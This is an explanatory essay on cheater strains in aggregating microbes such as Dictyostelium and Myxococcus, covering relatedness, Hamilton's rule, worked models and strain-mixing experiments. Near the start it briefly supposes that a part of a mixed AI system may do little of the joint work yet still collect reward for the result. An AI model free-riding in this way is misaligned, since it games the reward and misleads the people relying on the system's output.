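# Cheater cells in bodies formed by aggregation, and what they suggest for AI systems built from different models

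## How separate cells gather into one body, and what counts as cheating

In aggregative multicellularity, separate cells come together to form a body, whether or not they are related. In clonal multicellularity, which animals and plants share, every cell of a body descends from one founding cell and stays with the rest. *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity*, by Jahan, Larsen and colleagues, lists independent origins of aggregation in archaea, bacteria and eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Most of what biologists know about aggregation comes from two soil microbes, the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* and the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When food runs out, cells of either species build a fruiting body, a structure that makes and holds spores. Many of the cells die in the process, and the spores start the next generation.

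Because the cells arrive separately, one body can contain cells from different strains (genetically distinct lines). If a smaller share of one strain's cells die, that strain leaves more descendants than its partners, and biologists call it a cheater. The word describes an effect on numbers and doesn't imply intention. Any group that depends on cooperation among its parts is vulnerable to cheating, as Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multicellularity in animals* for genomes, cells and whole bodies. The same problem arises for a mixed AI system, a set of different models or separately trained agents that produce one result together. Separate training can give the parts different aims, and a part that does little of the work may still receive its share of any reward for the joint result.

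### The amoeba's life cycle

*D. discoideum* spends most of its life as single amoebae in forest soil, eating bacteria and dividing. The multicellular stage takes about 24 hours and begins when the bacteria run out. Some of the starving cells start to release pulses of cyclic AMP (cAMP), a small signalling molecule. Neighbouring cells detect it and release their own cAMP, which passes the pulse outward. They also crawl up the gradient. According to *Oscillatory cAMP cell-cell signalling persists during multicellular Dictyostelium development*, they do this while the concentration around them is rising, so each outgoing wave moves them a step inward. The cAMP does not build up evenly, because each cell responds only briefly. The soil-biology review *Lives in a gram of soil* explains that the cell's receptor loses sensitivity, the enzyme that makes cAMP soon stops working, and other enzymes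 break down the cAMP already made. The crawling cells merge into streams, and the streams merge into a mound of hundreds of thousands of amoebae, sometimes a million.

The mound then grows a tip, which keeps emitting cAMP. Cells from underneath move towards it and push it up into a finger. *A new social gene in Dictyostelium discoideum, chtB* reports that a laboratory strain formed loose aggregates at about 10 hours, tight ones at 12 and fingers at 16. The finger can topple over and become a slug, which crawls for hours towards light and warmth.

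Inside the slug, about 80% of the cells become precursors of spores and about 20% become precursors of stalk cells. *The Cellular and Developmental Roles of Cullins, Neddylation, and the COP9 Signalosome* adds that the 20% also supplies two smaller supporting parts, a cup and a disc at the base. *Evolution of developmental signalling in Dictyostelid social amoebas* describes how, when the slug settles, the cells at its tip turn into stalk and move downwards. They fill with vacuoles, which are pockets of fluid, then lay down cellulose walls and die. Most of the other cells climb the stalk and become spores. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, call stalk formation altruistic in the biological sense, because the stalk cells leave no descendants but lift the spores of other cells to where they disperse more easily.

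### The bacterium's life cycle

The rod-shaped cells of *M. xanthus* feed in swarms and together release the enzymes that break open other microbes. A starving cell accumulates an internal alarm molecule, then releases a mixture of amino acids and short peptides called the A-signal. Each cell releases very little, so a high concentration means that many starving cells are close by. The cells change course and pile up together only when the concentration passes a threshold.

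A second substance, the C-signal, stays attached to the cell and passes to other cells only by contact. Kroos, Wall and colleagues (2025) describe how its effect depends on the dose in *Milestones in the development of Myxococcus xanthus as a model multicellular bacterium*. A low level sets off rippling waves of movement in some strains, and a medium level causes aggregation. At high levels, inside the crowded aggregates, rods turn into round, thick-coated spores. The mounds form within 24 hours of starvation, and development finishes at about 72 hours.

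Far more cells die here than in the amoeba, though published figures differ. *Bacterial cell differentiation enables population level survival strategies* reports that about 80% of the cells in a fruiting body die and 1% to 15% become spores. *Understanding Microbial Divisions of Labor* describes bodies of about 100,000 cells, in which 60–80% die, about 10% become spores and the remaining 10–30% survive as "peripheral rods", which neither burst nor form spores. *Cell differentiation, aging, and death in spatially organized yeast communities*, a review of cell death in microbes, gives 50% dead, 30% rods and 20% spores, and notes that the extent of bursting depends on conditions. Some of the difference between these figures is therefore probably real variation between experiments.

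The deaths also come early. *Segregation of sister chromosomes during the shape change of developing Myxococcus xanthus* reports that in submerged cultures, about 70% of the rods had burst by 18 hours after starvation, but mature, resistant spores did not appear until 27 hours. The burst cells release nutrients and a protein that goes into the spore coat. It is an open question whether they die altruistically or as the outcome of competition within the swarm (Muñoz-Dorado, Marcos-Torres and colleagues, 2016, *Myxobacteria*). The answer matters for what counts as cheating, because a dead stalk cell in *Dictyostelium* has visibly contributed something, while a burst *Myxococcus* cell may simply have lost the competition.

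### Why animals and plants start from one cell

Neither life cycle has a single-cell bottleneck, a stage at which the next body starts from one cell. The amoebae live singly for most of their lives, but many of them come together to form each fruiting body. *M. xanthus* cells hardly separate at all. Their spores stay bound together, germinate together and resume life as a small swarm. Most animals and plants do pass through one cell, usually a fertilised egg. *Testing the coordination hypothesis* gives examples that do so even though they reproduce without sex, including a fish called the Amazon molly and several weevils.

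Starting from one cell makes all the cells of a body genetically alike, apart from new mutations. Biologists measure this likeness as relatedness (*r*), which is how much more alike two cells in one body are than two cells drawn at random from the population. It is 1 in a clone and 0 among unrelated cells. A body with equal numbers of two unrelated strains has an *r* of 0.5, since half of each cell's companions are its clonemates. When *r* is 1, the surviving cells carry the same genes as a cell that dies for the body. A gene that causes some cells to die can then persist as long as the deaths produce a net increase in the whole body's output.

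Mutations still arise as the body grows, and relatedness at the mutated gene is 0, however alike the cells are everywhere else. Suppose a mutation makes a cell skip the work of the body and turn into an egg more often than its neighbours do. Within that body, the mutant line outcompetes the normal cells. But the next body starts from a single egg, and if that egg carries the mutation, every cell in the new body skips the work (ignoring the second parent, for simplicity). Such a body competes poorly with other bodies, so the mutation declines too.

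Cancer is a familiar case of the same limit. Tumour cells outgrow their neighbours but usually die with the body they harm. Howe and colleagues note exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, where some tumours pass from one animal to another. These tumours have adaptations for evading their hosts' defences.

When bodies form by aggregation, a mutation may never be tested in a body made only of cells that carry it. A mutant spore may germinate close to normal ones, and its descendants may join a body of normal cells at the next famine and again at the one after. How often the mutation is tested this way depends on which cells are near each other when they starve.

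The one-cell start probably does not explain everything that animals and plants have achieved. In its favour, Howe and colleagues observe that complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell, whose cells cannot live apart, have evolved only in groups that formed by cell division. Yet many animals also reproduce by budding or splitting, which sends off thousands of cells at once and can carry a mutant along with its normal neighbours. Laboratories have kept a strain of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* for decades on splitting alone, and the worms seem to function as well as those that lay eggs. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* compared species across several origins of multicellularity and found that those with a strict one-cell stage had no more cells, and no more types of cell, than those that split. A one-cell start does restrain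 cheaters, but it may have evolved for another reason. In the mathematical model in *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles*, shedding one cell at a time often keeps the parent group as large as possible.

### Exploitation, defection and cheating

To call a strain a cheater, a laboratory needs a test. The most careful set of criteria comes from Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2024), in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, who wrote it for *M. xanthus*. They count the cells that go into a fruiting culture and the living spores that come out, once for each strain alone and once for the strains mixed. Two measures follow:

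*C* = log (spores per cell in the mixture) − log (spores per cell alone)

*W* = log (spores per cell of the strain in the mixture) − log (spores per cell of its partner in the same mixture)

*C* compares a strain's performance in a mixture with its performance alone, and *W* compares the strain with its partner. A strain exploits its partner if *C* is positive, meaning that it makes more spores per cell in the mixture than alone. The partner need not lose anything. A strain is an obligate defector if it makes significantly fewer spores alone than a reference strain, which is either the normal laboratory "wild type" or the defector's own ancestor. A strain cheats if it is an obligate defector and exploiting its partner gives it a positive *W*.

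A hypothetical example shows how a strain can exploit another without cheating. Strains A and B each turn 100,000 out of 1,000,000 cells into spores when they develop alone. When 500,000 cells of each are mixed, B makes 50,000 spores, as expected from its rate alone. A makes 100,000, twice the expected number, perhaps because B releases more of a signal that both strains respond to. A's *C* is log 0.2 − log 0.1, or about 0.3, so A exploits B. It also takes two-thirds of the spores. But A does not cheat by these criteria, because it is not a defector (it does as well alone as B does) and B has lost nothing.

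A true defector can also exploit its partner without outcompeting it. In *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development*, Hoang, Franklin and colleagues (2024) study a mutant that lacks the C-signal and cannot build mounds or spores by itself. When mixed with wild-type cells, it responds to their signal and makes spores. If the two strains start in equal numbers, the researchers call the result rescue when both make the same number of spores, and cheating only when the mutant makes more.

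Schaal and colleagues caution that a strain can meet their criteria for cheating without having evolved to exploit others. Whether a strain cheats also depends on conditions. One of their defectors cheated when the wild type had grown on rich food before starvation, but not when the wild type had grown on poor food.

Researchers also divide cheaters by what they can do alone. An obligate cheater cannot build a working body, or makes few or no spores, without a partner. *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater* (Medina, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) describes such strains in *D. discoideum* as unable to form stalk cells and as becoming spores in mixtures instead. A facultative cheater develops normally alone and takes more than its share only in mixtures. The difference matters, Walker and colleagues explain, because an obligate cheater that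 becomes common can end fruiting altogether, whereas a facultative one can spread and leave the population still able to build bodies. According to Schaal and colleagues, every cheater so far identified in *M. xanthus* is an obligate defector. Showing facultative cheating there would require evidence that a strain contributes less when it meets certain others. Spore counts alone cannot provide that evidence, since strain A in the invented case would have the same numbers if it were a facultative cheater that had held back in this way.

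*Dictyostelium* researchers have often used "cheater" more loosely, for any strain that is over-represented among the spores. In the study of the *chtB* mutant, a cheater must produce significantly more than 50% of the spores in an equal mix with its parent. The mutant produced 59.9%, against 50.1% for a control. *Cheating by Exploitation of Developmental Prestalk Patterning in Dictyostelium discoideum* calls strains that make about half of the spores "neutral". Since *chtB* develops normally alone, it counts as a facultative cheater in this usage, though it would not count as a defector in the sense of Schaal and colleagues.

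The looser rule has a sensible basis, because an excess of spores can show that a strain has supplied less of the stalk. If two strains each supply 50 cells to a mixed body with the usual 80 spores and 20 stalk cells, a strain with 60% of the spores has put 48 cells into spores and only 2 into the stalk, while its partner has put 18 into the stalk. This inference holds only if nothing else alters the count, such as one strain losing more cells than the other before the spores are counted. Even a true excess of spores may benefit a strain less than it appears to. *Fitness Trade-offs Result in the Illusion of Social Success* (Wolf, Howie and colleagues, 2015) raises this objection.

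## What theory predicts for bodies without a single-cell stage

A cheater that takes an extra share of the spores in one body does not necessarily become more common in the population. If bodies work badly with cheaters in them, the cheater has a larger share of a smaller total. The outcome over many generations depends on how often cheaters end up in bodies with one another. Theorists usually begin with a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A gene for a costly act spreads when

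*rb* > *c*

In the form that Jahan and colleagues give, *c* is the fitness, or number of descendants, that an individual loses by performing the act, *b* is the fitness that the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Suppose an amoeba that dies in the stalk gives up one descendant, and its death adds three among its companions. Genes for dying in the stalk then spread if *r* is above one third, because *r* times *b* must exceed *c*. If the cells are unrelated, *r* is zero and these genes do not spread, however large the gain.

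The *r* that matters for a cheater is likeness at the cheating gene itself. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007), in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, write it as

*r* = (*p*ᵧ − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the frequency of the gene in the whole population and *p*ᵧ is its average frequency in the bodies that cheaters belong to. While the cheater is rare, *p* is close to 0 and *r* is roughly equal to *p*ᵧ. Relatedness then has a concrete meaning, which is the share of cheaters in a typical cheater's own body.

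Selection acts on such a gene both inside and between bodies. Cheaters increase relative to cooperators inside a mixed body, but bodies with fewer cheaters release more spores. The balance between these effects depends on relatedness, because *r* also equals the fraction of the population's variation in the gene that lies between bodies. Selection acts only inside bodies when *r* is 0, because every body then has the same mixture, and only between bodies when *r* is 1, because no body is then mixed.

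### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are illustrative, not measured. Cooperators turn 80% of their cells into spores and the rest into stalk, while an obligate cheater turns all of its cells into spores. A body with too little stalk loses spores, so the model assumes that if cheaters make up a share *x* of the body, only a fraction (1 − *x*) of its spores succeed. Each cooperator cell therefore leaves 0.8 × (1 − *x*) successful spores on average, and each cheater cell leaves 1 − *x*. Cheater cells leave 1.25 times as many successful spores as cooperator cells in the same body, but a body made only of cheaters leaves none.

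Suppose two bodies have 1,000 cells each, one with 100 cheaters and the other with 500. The first produces 738 spores, and cheaters rise from 10% of the cells to 12.2% of the spores. The second produces only 450 spores, and cheaters rise from 50% to 55.6%. Across both bodies, however, cheaters fall from 30% of the cells to 28.6% of the spores, because the body with more cheaters produces fewer spores.

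If all bodies are well mixed, this compensation disappears. Cheaters at 10% of the population make up 10% of every body and rise to about 12.2% after one round of fruiting. The ratio of cheaters to cooperators grows by a quarter every round, however many cheaters the bodies contain. Cheaters make up just over half the population after ten rounds and about 91% after twenty. By then the population makes about 0.09 spores per cell, compared with 0.8 before the cheaters appeared.

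Suppose that a fraction *r* of bodies is clonal and the rest are well mixed. A rare obligate cheater leaves no spores from the clonal bodies. In the mixed ones it is too scarce to do much damage, so it leaves one spore per cell. It therefore averages 1 − *r* spores per cell, while cooperators average 0.8, so the cheater spreads only when *r* is below 0.2. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold. A cooperating cell gives up 0.2 of a spore (*c*), and a cell certain to become a spore leaves one more spore when its companions are all cooperators than when they are all cheaters (*b*). Cooperation holds when *rb* > *c*, which here means *r* > 0.2.

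Below the threshold, the cheater does not take over. When 10% of bodies are clonal, it rises to about 56% of the population and stops there, because mixed bodies then produce so few spores that the higher output of clonal cooperators offsets the cheater's advantage within mixed bodies. The population then produces half as many spores as it did before the cheater spread.

Bodies may also grow from a fixed number of founders, *n*. If the founders are drawn at random and multiply equally, *r* is 1/*n*. A rare cheater then makes up 1/*n* of the body it joins and leaves 1 − 1/*n* spores per cell. This exceeds 0.8 only when *n* is greater than 5, so a body with five founders or fewer keeps the cheater out, even though a body with five founders is far from clonal.

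A facultative cheater is harder to stop. Suppose it behaves normally in clonal bodies, leaving 0.8 spores per cell like other cells, and skips the stalk only in mixtures. When a fraction *r* of bodies is clonal, a rare cheater leaves an average of 0.8*r* + (1 − *r*) spores per cell, which is above 0.8 for any *r* below 1. High relatedness shrinks this advantage but never reverses it. But with random founders, every body with more than one founder is a mixture, and the cheater damages its own body. It then spreads only when there are more than five founders, as the obligate cheater does.

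Many real cheaters probably lie between these extremes and do somewhat badly alone. Gilbert and colleagues published a formula of the same kind that covers them. They assumed that 25% of cells form the stalk and that the cheater loses a fraction *k* of its spores when it fruits alone. With *r* again as the fraction of clonal bodies, a rare cheater spreads if

[0.75*r*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *r*)] / 0.75 > 1

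For a cheater that fails completely when alone (*k* = 1), the threshold is 0.25, so in both versions it equals the fraction of cells that the cheater saves from the stalk. If half of all bodies are clonal, a cheater can lose up to a third of its spores when alone and still spread. If 90% are clonal, it can lose less than 4%. From the wild fruiting bodies they sampled, Gilbert and colleagues estimated that a cheater could lose at most 16.6%, even on a cautious reading of their data. So only cheaters that do little harm when alone can spread at high relatedness, and these are also the least dangerous to the population.

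### What a single-cell start adds

High average relatedness and a single-cell bottleneck both keep destructive cheaters rare, but they affect mild ones differently. Queller (2000), in *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions*, attributes the evolution of both animal bodies and insect colonies to high relatedness, which allowed some members to give up reproduction. Jahan and colleagues draw on this work for the point that a bottleneck lets a new cheater benefit for only one generation.

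The illustrative model shows how much this limit matters. In it, a mild cheater skips the stalk in mixtures and loses 2% of its spores when alone. If 90% of bodies are clonal in every round, the cheater gains about 0.7% a round on the cooperators, so its numbers double relative to theirs in about a hundred rounds. If instead every body starts from one cell and the same mutation arises while a body is growing, the mutant cells gain 25% in that body, once. From the next round on, they found bodies of their own and lose 2% each time, which cancels the gain in about eleven rounds.

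New mutants keep appearing, and some may multiply faster than their neighbours before the body fruits. In slides for a 2013 talk, Queller described such a "replication-rate cheater" by its advantage per cell generation, the mutation rate and the advantage that normal bodies have over mutant ones. In an example with invented values, a single cell divides through 20 generations into about a million cells, one division in a million produces a mutant, and mutants multiply 10% faster per generation. By the end, about 57 cells in the million are mutants, compared with 20 if they had no advantage. If a body founded by a mutant then leaves 10% fewer spores than a normal one, mutants settle at about 0.06% of the population. Without a bottleneck, in well-mixed bodies, the same mutants would increase nearly sevenfold relative to normal cells in every life cycle and carry the whole gain into the next.

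Mutation and competition inside a clonal body are usually too weak to spread a destructive cheater, and the experiments in *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient* support this for *D. discoideum*. But average relatedness may be unreliable as the only measure. Inglis, Ryu and colleagues (2017) compared several ways of growing and transferring amoebae in *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity in synthetic lifecycles?* Their cheater increased most under a treatment meant to give intermediate relatedness, because it also grew faster.

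Organisms that aggregate may still pass through a single-cell stage occasionally, for example when a single spore lands in an empty patch of soil. Even these rare bottlenecks can be enough to keep obligate cheaters from taking over. An obligate cheater that cannot make any spores alone disappears in the first round in which all bodies are clonal, however long it has been spreading. One that makes a tenth as many spores alone as a cooperator does slowly declines if ten rounds of complete mixing come between clonal ones, because the ratio of cheaters to cooperators grows 9.3-fold over the mixed rounds and then falls tenfold in the clonal one.

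The timing of clonal bodies matters as well as their number. If one body in eleven were clonal in every round, the same cheater would gain about 15% a round, because most of its copies would be in mixed bodies each time, whereas a clonal round affects every copy at once. Real populations must lie between these two cases, since different patches of soil go through bottlenecks at different times.

Medina and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why nobody has found obligate cheaters in wild *D. discoideum*. They think a strain probably ends up in clonal bodies often enough to need a stalk of its own. They add that mixed bodies may have shorter stalks, which would hurt the cheater even when it has a partner. A facultative cheater loses nothing in a clonal round, so its spread pauses and then resumes.

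### Staying together and coming together

These arguments are part of a longer dispute over how much conflict between cells has shaped multicellular life. The biologist Leo Buss gave it a large role in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987). According to Queller's slides, Buss held that genetically different cell lines inside one individual compete by multiplying faster, moving to a better position in the embryo, or inducing other cells to take on the work of the body. Bodies evolved controls in response, such as setting aside future egg and sperm cells early in development. Queller accepted that all of this could happen in bodies that form by aggregation, but doubted it for bodies that start from one cell, where a selfish line has very little time to gain.

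Richard Michod, another theorist of multicellularity, treated the problem as selection at several levels, in which groups of cooperating cells become so integrated that they turn into individuals. His approach covers both daughter cells that stay attached and separate cells that aggregate. In *Evolutionary construction by staying together and coming together*, Tarnita, Taubes and Nowak (2012) object that the two processes are too different to share one explanation, and build a separate mathematical model for each.

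In both models, some cells can form groups and compete with cells that always live alone. Group living can spread only if cells in groups of some size reproduce faster than solitary cells. When daughter cells stay together, a rare mutant can build a group from its own offspring, even if this ability slightly slows its reproduction while it is alone. A rare mutant that depends on aggregation has no other cells to join, so if the ability to aggregate slows a lone cell's reproduction at all, the mutant type must become fairly common by chance before it can spread. Aggregation, however, can produce large groups quickly, which helps where only large groups do better than single cells. In that case, cells that stay together may lose the competition before their groups are big enough.

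Cheating also arises differently in the two models. When daughters stay together, cheaters can appear only by mutation, and cooperation survives if the mutation rate stays below a threshold. In one example from Tarnita and colleagues, cells in groups of four to eight reproduce twice as fast as solitary cells. The threshold is then about 0.0081, or roughly one mutant per 120 new cells, which is far above the mutation rate of ordinary genes.

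When bodies form by aggregation, a cheater can arrive from outside and join group after group. The interaction becomes a game between strategies, and Tarnita and colleagues expect the cheater to win unless some further mechanism, such as spatial structure or kin discrimination, protects cooperators. They also worked through a case in which groups never exceed two cells. Two cheaters cannot pair in this case, and a mixed pair produces only more cheaters. Cooperators resist invasion if cells find partners fast enough. When groups are larger and solitary cells are also present, they suggest, the three types could replace one another in a cycle, with cheaters beating cooperators, solitary cells beating cheaters and cooperators beating solitary cells.

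From this they conclude that aggregation alone does not create higher-level individuals, and that an organism that always needs it "can never fully resolve the tension" between its different types. The species comparison in *Group Formation Relatedness and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (2013) fits this conclusion, since nine of 12 lineages with clonal groups had become permanently multicellular and none of the five with possibly mixed groups had. Jahan and colleagues, however, find aggregating organisms "not really so different" from those that start from one cell, because both keep relatedness high. In their account, an amoeba's daughters also stay near one another as they feed and divide, though unattached, and they meet again in the same body when food runs out.

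Both positions can be right, because they concern different cheaters. At a relatedness of 0.9 or more, the illustrative model excludes any cheater that fails on its own, the kind that most concerns Jahan and colleagues. It does not exclude facultative cheaters or very mild ones, which a strict single-cell start would stop. The remaining conflict is small but permanent, as Tarnita and colleagues maintain. Their models, which they describe as preliminary, do not measure its size in any real species.

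### Relaxing the assumptions

The illustrative model makes the damage proportional to the number of cheaters. A real body might tolerate a few and then collapse, which the model can represent with a factor of (1 − *x*²) instead of (1 − *x*). If some bodies are clonal and the rest well mixed, the relatedness threshold for a rare obligate cheater stays at 0.2, because cheaters make up either all of a body or almost none of it. With random founders, the cheater now spreads with only three founders, when relatedness is one third. If the first few cheaters do most of the harm, as with a factor of (1 − *x*)², it needs ten founders to spread. So a cheater can spread in one population and fail in another with the same average relatedness, depending on how the strangers are distributed among the bodies.

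Published models have also moved away from proportional benefits. *Games of multicellularity* (2016) gives an example in which a group shares its reproductive success equally among its members, and the only conflict within the group comes from a constant cost to cooperators. The usual model of a shared good with proportional benefits does not describe that conflict. *Clonality and non-linearity drive facultative-cooperation allele diversity* separates how often groups are clonal from how closely related the strains are in the other groups, a distinction that an average hides. It reports that strains able to adjust their cooperation can persist and resist cheaters when most groups are clonal, even if the remaining groups bring together nearly unrelated cells.

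Adjustable behaviour also changes how a successful cheater affects the population. Suppose every strain in the illustrative model becomes a facultative cheater and skips the stalk whenever it meets strangers. All mixed bodies then fail, but clonal bodies still work, so if 90% of bodies are clonal, the population loses 10% of its output. High relatedness limits the damage from such a cheater but does not stop it from spreading.

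The model also assumes that finding relatives has no drawbacks for cells. But cooperators that sort themselves perfectly from everyone else might lose, for example, 5% of their spores because sorting takes time or leaves them in smaller bodies. In a well-mixed population, cooperators that do not sort lose a fraction of their spores equal to the cheaters' share of the cells, so sorting helps only while that share is above 5%. If sorting works and cheaters become rare, cooperators that do not sort do better, and cheaters can return. Recognition may still last because, as Jahan and colleagues point out, strains that evolved apart may develop badly together, in which case avoiding strangers helps even when none of them cheats.

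Cooperators can also gather without recognising kin. *Differential Adhesion between Moving Particles* (Garcia, Brunnet and De Monte, 2014) simulates cells as particles that move across a plane and go through rounds of aggregation, reproduction and dispersal. Some are stickier than others, which directly lowers their own fitness. The usual explanations of cooperation work poorly for chimeric groups, whose cells are unrelated and scatter after each round, but differences in stickiness can still bring cooperators together. *The evolution of adhesiveness as a social adaptation* (Garcia, Doulcier and De Monte, 2015) finds, in a mathematical model, that stickiness tends to evolve to one extreme or the other. Cohesive groups can evolve through small mutations, but only if cells are already somewhat sticky. Less sticky cells are more often left out of groups altogether, which can offset the direct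 disadvantage of being stickier.

This starting requirement resembles the barrier that Tarnita and colleagues found for rare aggregating mutants. The result is consistent with Hamilton's rule if *r* measures likeness at the gene for stickiness, as in the formula of Gilbert and colleagues. But a strain could then have a high *r* for that gene and an *r* near 0 for the rest of its genome, and the high *r* would not select against cheating mutations in other genes.

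The model also follows only one cooperative trait, whereas a strain of *M. xanthus* cooperates in several ways. *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits* (Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) found that tighter bottlenecks favoured fruiting and growth at the expense of predation and germination. Finally, the worked examples treat relatedness as fixed, although the traits that determine it also evolve. *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Ryan, Powers and Watson, 2015) argues that a theory of cooperation should also explain how cooperators came to be grouped together, and it includes bottlenecks among the traits that need explaining. For instance, a mutation that makes spores travel singly would raise relatedness in the bodies its descendants form, while one that makes spores from different bodies mix would lower it.

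## Mixing experiments with natural strains

The models so far assume that some strains gain by skipping work. To find out whether wild strains do, biologists grow two strains separately, wash away the food to starve them, bring both to the same density and mix them, usually half and half. They then count each strain's spores. The mixture contains the same total number of cells as the pure cultures used for comparison, because thinly spread cells develop poorly even when they all belong to one strain.

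The researchers also need to tell the two strains' spores apart. For *M. xanthus*, they use strains that resist different antibiotics. After five days of starvation, they heat the cells to 50 °C for two hours, which kills everything except spores. They then spread the survivors on plates containing one antibiotic or the other. Each spore that germinates grows into a colony, so the number of colonies on each plate gives the count for one strain. For *D. discoideum*, researchers often give one strain a fluorescent protein and count the glowing spores under a microscope.

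### Relative fitness and the mixing effect

Schaal and colleagues use two measures. The mixing effect *C* compares a strain's performance in a mixture with its performance alone, and relative fitness *W* compares its performance in the mixture with its partner's. Both are base-10 logarithms, so a value of 1 means a tenfold difference.

Suppose that 1,000,000 cells of strain A make 100,000 spores alone, while 1,000,000 cells of strain B make 10,000. A mixture with 500,000 cells of each should then make 50,000 A spores and 5,000 B spores. Suppose it instead makes 25,000 A spores and 250 B spores.

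*C* for A = log 0.05 − log 0.1 = −0.3

*C* for B = log 0.0005 − log 0.01 = −1.3

*W* for A against B = log 0.05 − log 0.0005 = 2

A makes a hundred times as many spores as B, but it has not exploited B, because it does worse in the mixture than alone. The mixture makes less than half the expected number of spores. A would have made ten times as many spores as B even if neither had affected the other, so the predicted *W* is 1. The other factor of ten comes from the interaction, which reduces B's spore production by a larger factor than A's. The actual *W* always equals the predicted *W* plus A's *C* minus B's *C*.

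The highest *C* a strain can reach differs greatly between the two species. About 80% of the cells in a *D. discoideum* body already become spores, so unless a strain's cells divide during development, it can raise its spore output by at most a quarter, which gives a *C* of about 0.1. If only 10% of *M. xanthus* cells become spores, a strain could in principle raise its output tenfold.

### Wild amoebae

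In 2000, Strassmann, Zhu and Queller mixed *D. discoideum* strains from one field population. The strains readily built bodies together, and half of the mixtures had a clear winner and loser. In 2009, Buttery, Rozen, Wolf and Thompson asked how much of such an inequality comes from differences that strains already show when they develop alone. Strains from nature vary widely in how many of their cells become spores when alone, and *A Simple Mechanism for Complex Social Behavior* explains that researchers call this a fixed strategy. If 100 cells of strain A always produce 85 spores and 100 cells of strain B always produce 75, A gets 53% of the spores in an equal mix without reacting to B. A facultative strategy appears only in mixtures, where a strain may put more of its own cells into spores than it does alone or cause its partner to put in fewer. Buttery and colleagues found both fixed and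 facultative differences.

Noh, Christopher and colleagues (2020), in *Wild Dictyostelium discoideum social amoebae show plastic responses*, combined four pairs of strains from Virginia in equal numbers and measured gene activity when the cells had just formed tight mounds. Out of more than 10,000 genes, 102 differed in activity between mixed and pure mounds. In mixed mounds, genes involved in responding to cAMP were more active and genes for copying DNA were less active. Development also seemed slightly delayed. The researchers interpret this as poor coordination caused by conflict, although strains without conflict could also coordinate poorly if their signals do not match.

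In this species, mixing strains usually does not lower the total number of spores, and Buttery and colleagues found that it could raise the total. *Testing the coordination hypothesis* notes that the extra spores may leave fewer cells for the stalk. Mixed slugs also travel less far than pure slugs that started with the same number of cells.

### Investment that depends on a strain's share

A strain may cheat in some bodies and cooperate in others. Madgwick, Stewart, Belcher, Thompson and Wolf (2018) proposed that a strain should put more of its cells into the stalk when it makes up more of the body. In such a mixture, a strain's relatedness to the group is its share of the cells. Madgwick and Wolf (2020), in *Evolution of strategic cooperation*, derive the same dependence on relatedness from a general game in which each player can adjust how much it contributes.

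A simplified version, with illustrative numbers, shows why. Suppose a body has 100 cells, and the chance that each spore succeeds is proportional to the fourth root of the number of stalk cells. Moving one cell from spores to stalk costs its strain one spore but helps all the strain's other spores. For the strain, the gain outweighs the loss until

stalk cells in the whole body = (the strain's own spores) / 4

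A strain alone does best with 20 stalk cells and 80 spores. If strain A supplies 90 of the cells and B supplies 10, A does best with 18 stalk cells and 72 spores. B then does best by supplying no stalk, because even its full 10 spores would justify only 2.5 stalk cells and the body already has 18. B produces 12% of the spores from 10% of the cells, so it looks like a cheater. If the proportions are reversed, B builds the whole stalk and A looks like the cheater, though neither strain has changed its rule.

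When the two strains are mixed in equal numbers, each supplies about 5.6 stalk cells and 44.4 spores. The body then has only 11 stalk cells. It makes 89 spores, compared with 80 in a pure body, but about 4% fewer spores succeed overall. An even mixture is the worst case for the group, and the higher spore count can hide the damage.

Madgwick and colleagues tested their model by mixing natural strains in different proportions and estimating how much each put into the stalk. As predicted, a strain's investment rose with its share of the cells. Strains also partly separated from each other when neither had a large majority, which reduced the loss. *Developmental constraints enforce altruism and avert the tragedy of the commons* fitted the same game to several more sets of strains and concluded that the way the body develops keeps strains contributing to the stalk even when their selfish interests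 would favour contributing less.

### Wild bacteria

Mixing does far more damage in *M. xanthus*. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, tested nine strains from Canada, Greece, India, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States, all of which fruited well alone. They mixed the strains in all 36 possible pairs, with equal numbers of each strain and about 500 million cells per plate. Of the 36 mixtures, 34 made fewer spores than predicted from the strains' separate performance, and half made less than 50% of the expected number. The other two seemed to make more, but neither increase was statistically significant. One pair, from Greece and Washington State, left no spores when the researchers started it at a fifth of the usual density, although both strains did well alone at that density.

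In 20 of the 36 pairs, both strains did worse than alone, so both had a negative *C*. In the other 16, one strain gained (positive *C*) while its partner lost. The average *C* across all strains and pairs was −1.85, which means that a strain's rate of spore production fell about 70-fold on average in a mixture. In one of the most uneven pairs, a strain from California made about 27,000 times as many spores as its partner from Ontario.

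The strains formed an almost perfect ranking. Only one of the 84 possible trios was circular, with the New York strain beating the Californian strain, which beat the Minnesotan strain, which in turn beat the New York strain. The number of spores a strain produced by itself did not predict its rank. Differences in solitary output explained about 1% of the variation in *W*, while differences in *C* explained about 97%. This contrast is partly due to the design, since Fiegna and Velicer had picked strains that all sporulate well by themselves, which left little variation in solitary output.

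To check that the gains were real, they repeated two pairings with the stronger strain making up 32% of the cells. The Californian strain made spores 1.6 times as efficiently when mixed with the Taiwanese strain as it did alone, and the Taiwanese strain made them 2.1 times as efficiently when mixed with the Indian one. Each comparison had only three replicates. When Schaal and colleagues mixed the same three strains almost twenty years later, the Californian and Taiwanese strains both exploited the Indian one again, but the Californian strain's gain from the Taiwanese one was no longer significant.

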